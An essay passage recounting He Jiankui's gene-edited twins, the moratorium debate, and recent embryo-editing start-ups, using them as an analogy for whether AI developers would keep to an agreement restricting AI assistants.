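Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's project. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had been He's doctoral adviser, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the couples gave their consent, though Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done human research. In April 2018, He emailed Stephen Quake of Stanford and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello to say that a woman was pregnant. Matthew Porteus, also of Stanford, said he had told He in person that the plan was reckless. Stanford later cleared its researchers of misconduct.

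The public found out on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review reported on documents from a Chinese trial registry. He Jiankui then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born. By his own data, one twin still had a normal copy of CCR5, and neither had the natural protective mutation, so he couldn't know whether either girl was resistant to HIV. He defended the work at a second summit, held in Hong Kong that week, and revealed another pregnancy. The third child was born in 2019.

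That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted them of illegal medical practice, because China's 2003 guidelines prohibited implanting an edited embryo but set no criminal penalty for it.

### Why nobody stopped him

About 20 months passed between the first recruitment and the news reports, longer than the delay of about 15 months at which firms in the five-firm example start to defect. But He Jiankui doesn't seem to have been trying to win a market. His application for ethics approval compared the work to in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. A payment for holding back would probably not have tempted someone who expected that kind of fame.

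The 2015 conditions also left a lot to interpretation, because the organisers didn't specify who would decide that editing was safe enough or how anyone would recognise a consensus. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed statements from many countries and found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being, while a committee of the US academies tentatively supported it under certain conditions. A scientist looking for permission could therefore rely on the committee's position. He Jiankui went further and published his own ethical principles the day after the news broke, in a journal that later retracted them.

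The scientists who had doubts could argue with him or write to his university, but there was no international body they could report him to. Some of them also believed he had ethical approval. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a system for reporting illegal or unsafe gene-editing research. The whistleblower channels that Scher recommends would serve the same purpose under a restriction agreement.

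### What happened after the defection

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. Implanting a gene-edited embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

A few people wanted to follow He Jiankui's example. Within days of the announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked him for training. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has announced no pregnancy. Nobody appears to have confirmed the birth of a fourth gene-edited child.

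The absence of further reported births is weaker evidence of compliance than it may seem, because an edited child looks like any other. The public learned of the twins from a registry entry and from a scientist who wanted credit. However, a clinic selling edited embryos would have to advertise, so a large secret trade is unlikely.

In the five-firm example, the other firms punish a defector by defecting too. Scientists didn't respond to the 2018 births that way, partly because most of them didn't want to make edited babies yet and partly because the Chinese government punished the defector for them. One violation therefore didn't end the restraint. A restriction agreement might also survive a first violation if a government imposed the penalty, but its members would still see the defector earn money they had given up.

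China's tighter rules haven't made local oversight reliable. In November 2026 Chinese authorities dismissed two researchers over a trial of non-heritable gene editing in which a child died. According to Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death*, a hospital ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence, and the researchers left the death out of a paper they published in February. The news came out only in July, when Science and Retraction Watch reported it.

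### Calls for a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit thought heritable editing was still too risky to try in people. But they also said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials" (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). A scientist could easily have read this as a sign that permission was coming.

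Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed a firmer rule in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, published in Nature in March 2019. They wanted governments to promise not to allow any pregnancies involving heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, published its reasons and had broad support at home. Each country would make the promise voluntarily and keep the right to decide for itself.

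Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium offered no route to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, worried that firm rules would be hard to change as the science advanced. A more basic objection is that He Jiankui had ignored the 2015 statement, and someone like him would ignore a new one. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) dismissed the earlier statement's effect as "a fat lot of good". But Lander and colleagues wanted promises from governments, which can imprison people, whereas the 2015 organisers had appealed mainly to scientists.

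Many governments already had policies on heritable genome editing. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries they surveyed. Of these 96, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Countries agreed much less about laboratory research on edited embryos. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 prohibited it, 11 permitted it and 56 had no policy.

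Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, and China's experience shows how little a guideline can do by itself. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained in *Response to Levrier re*, a later reply to a critic, that they had classified the texts without predicting how courts or legislatures might reinterpret them. The survey is still good evidence that governments can reach nearly the same rule without signing a treaty.

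In May 2025 three organisations that promote cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), their leaders estimated that researchers would need "much more than a decade" to understand the risks fully. Presumably, then, they expected to renew the moratorium. One of the three, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that develop treatments for living patients. Those companies lose nothing by staying out of heritable editing, and another scandal could hurt their business. The leading AI developers have the opposite interest because their business is selling assistants.

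### The start-ups

The new calls for restraint came as investors grew more interested. Base editing and prime editing, two newer forms of CRISPR, can rewrite DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids many of the older method's errors. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported in June that researchers had used a technique of this kind on human embryos.

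Even with better tools, an edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Doctors can safely test only a few cells, so they can't be sure that the rest were edited correctly.

| Company | Plans | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive, San Francisco | Research on preventing inherited disease, possibly in the United Arab Emirates | Active |
| Origin Genomics, New York | Research only in the United States, while seeking a change in the law | Active |
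| Manhattan Genomics, New York | Correcting disease mutations in embryos | Closed |
| Bootstrap Bio, California | Preventing disease and improving traits such as intelligence | Closed |

Preventive has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025), which named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among its backers. Preventive says it won't begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics.

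In the United States, Congress has blocked these companies for about a decade with a paragraph of roughly 100 words in its annual spending bills. The paragraph stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew it every year, which gives opponents regular chances to remove it. Tie hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to drop it, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

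A company could also go abroad. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that with enough money "you could probably get this done" overseas in 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder had suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which patients travel to wherever the rules are loosest.

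The Broad Institute's licensing terms may slow the companies more than foreign laws do. The institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids licensees to use its CRISPR tools for heritable editing. A clinic in a country where the patents don't apply could ignore this ban, but an American company that hopes to earn money from the technology would find that harder.

### Widening the market

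Companies that edit embryos only to prevent serious disease would have few customers. Most couples at risk can already have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 genetic disorders, that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to parents who were almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. The numbers are higher elsewhere, with perhaps 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

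Some supporters who would first use editing to prevent serious disease also see reasons to extend it. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would begin with couples who can't have a healthy embryo. If editing proved safe, she would consider offering it to couples who produce only a few embryos, some of them affected. NPR interviewed a couple in this position who had gone through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They had invested in Origin and donated three embryos to it.

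Others want to improve healthy children. Berry argued that editing offers hardly any benefit against disease and that its real use is enhancement, such as making babies taller or smarter. Scientists doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing. But companies that started with serious disease could still expand gradually into enhancement.

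Adoption could also create more demand. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University expects that many parents would edit their children reluctantly, because other parents were doing it. Workers could feel the same pressure to use an AI assistant once their colleagues had one.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Gene-edited babies | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from defecting | Small unless parents can buy enhancement | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
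| Capable actors | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | A few leading developers, plus anyone running an open model |
| Visibility | No outward sign in the child | Obvious when on public sale, hidden when used internally |
| Reversibility | Permanent in the child and possibly in descendants | A company can withdraw its own service but not published weights |
| Public demand | Few couples without an alternative | More than a billion weekly users |

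This case offers little comfort about AI, mainly because gene editing is much less profitable. If parents paid $1 million per birth for a dozen US births a year, the market would be worth $12 million. Enhancement could bring in much more. IVF accounted for about 96,000 US births in 2023, and if the parents in a tenth of them paid $50,000 each, companies would earn $480 million a year. That is still about 0.6% of Anthropic's latest run rate. In the five-firm example, no firm gains by leaving when the market is worth less than the safety its departure would destroy, so the example predicts restraint in gene editing.

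The start-ups fit the argument that restraint breaks down. They appeared as the tools improved and investors began to expect a market, and at least one considered working in a country with looser rules. He Jiankui's experiment supports the narrower point that a norm nobody monitors can fail as soon as one determined person ignores it.

The race models predict more danger with more competitors, and far more laboratories can edit an embryo than can train a leading AI model. Yet only one group is known to have produced gene-edited children in the eight years to late 2026. Most scientists had little to gain from doing so and would have risked their careers, and in many countries they would also have broken the law. This suggests that the number of potential defectors matters less when few want to defect.

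Public opinion helped, though it was less hostile than the laws suggest. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, though majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Politicians could therefore ban heritable editing without taking anything away from voters, which they couldn't do if they banned assistants.

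Some pressures on AI developers hardly exist in gene editing. A scientist who refuses to edit an embryo doesn't usually lose the couple to a rival, because there is almost nobody else for them to go to. The first clinic to defect doesn't gain much of a lead either, because it learns slowly from its customers. Nobody can know for decades whether an edited child will stay healthy, while Cursor can improve its coding agent several times a day. Parents and doctors are also cautious because a mistake could be permanent, whereas someone who tries an AI tutor can stop using it.

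The closest parallel to the 2018 births is a general-purpose model that a developer secretly trains for its own staff. As with the pregnancies, there would be no public customers who could reveal it, and the few outsiders who knew might assume that somebody had approved it.
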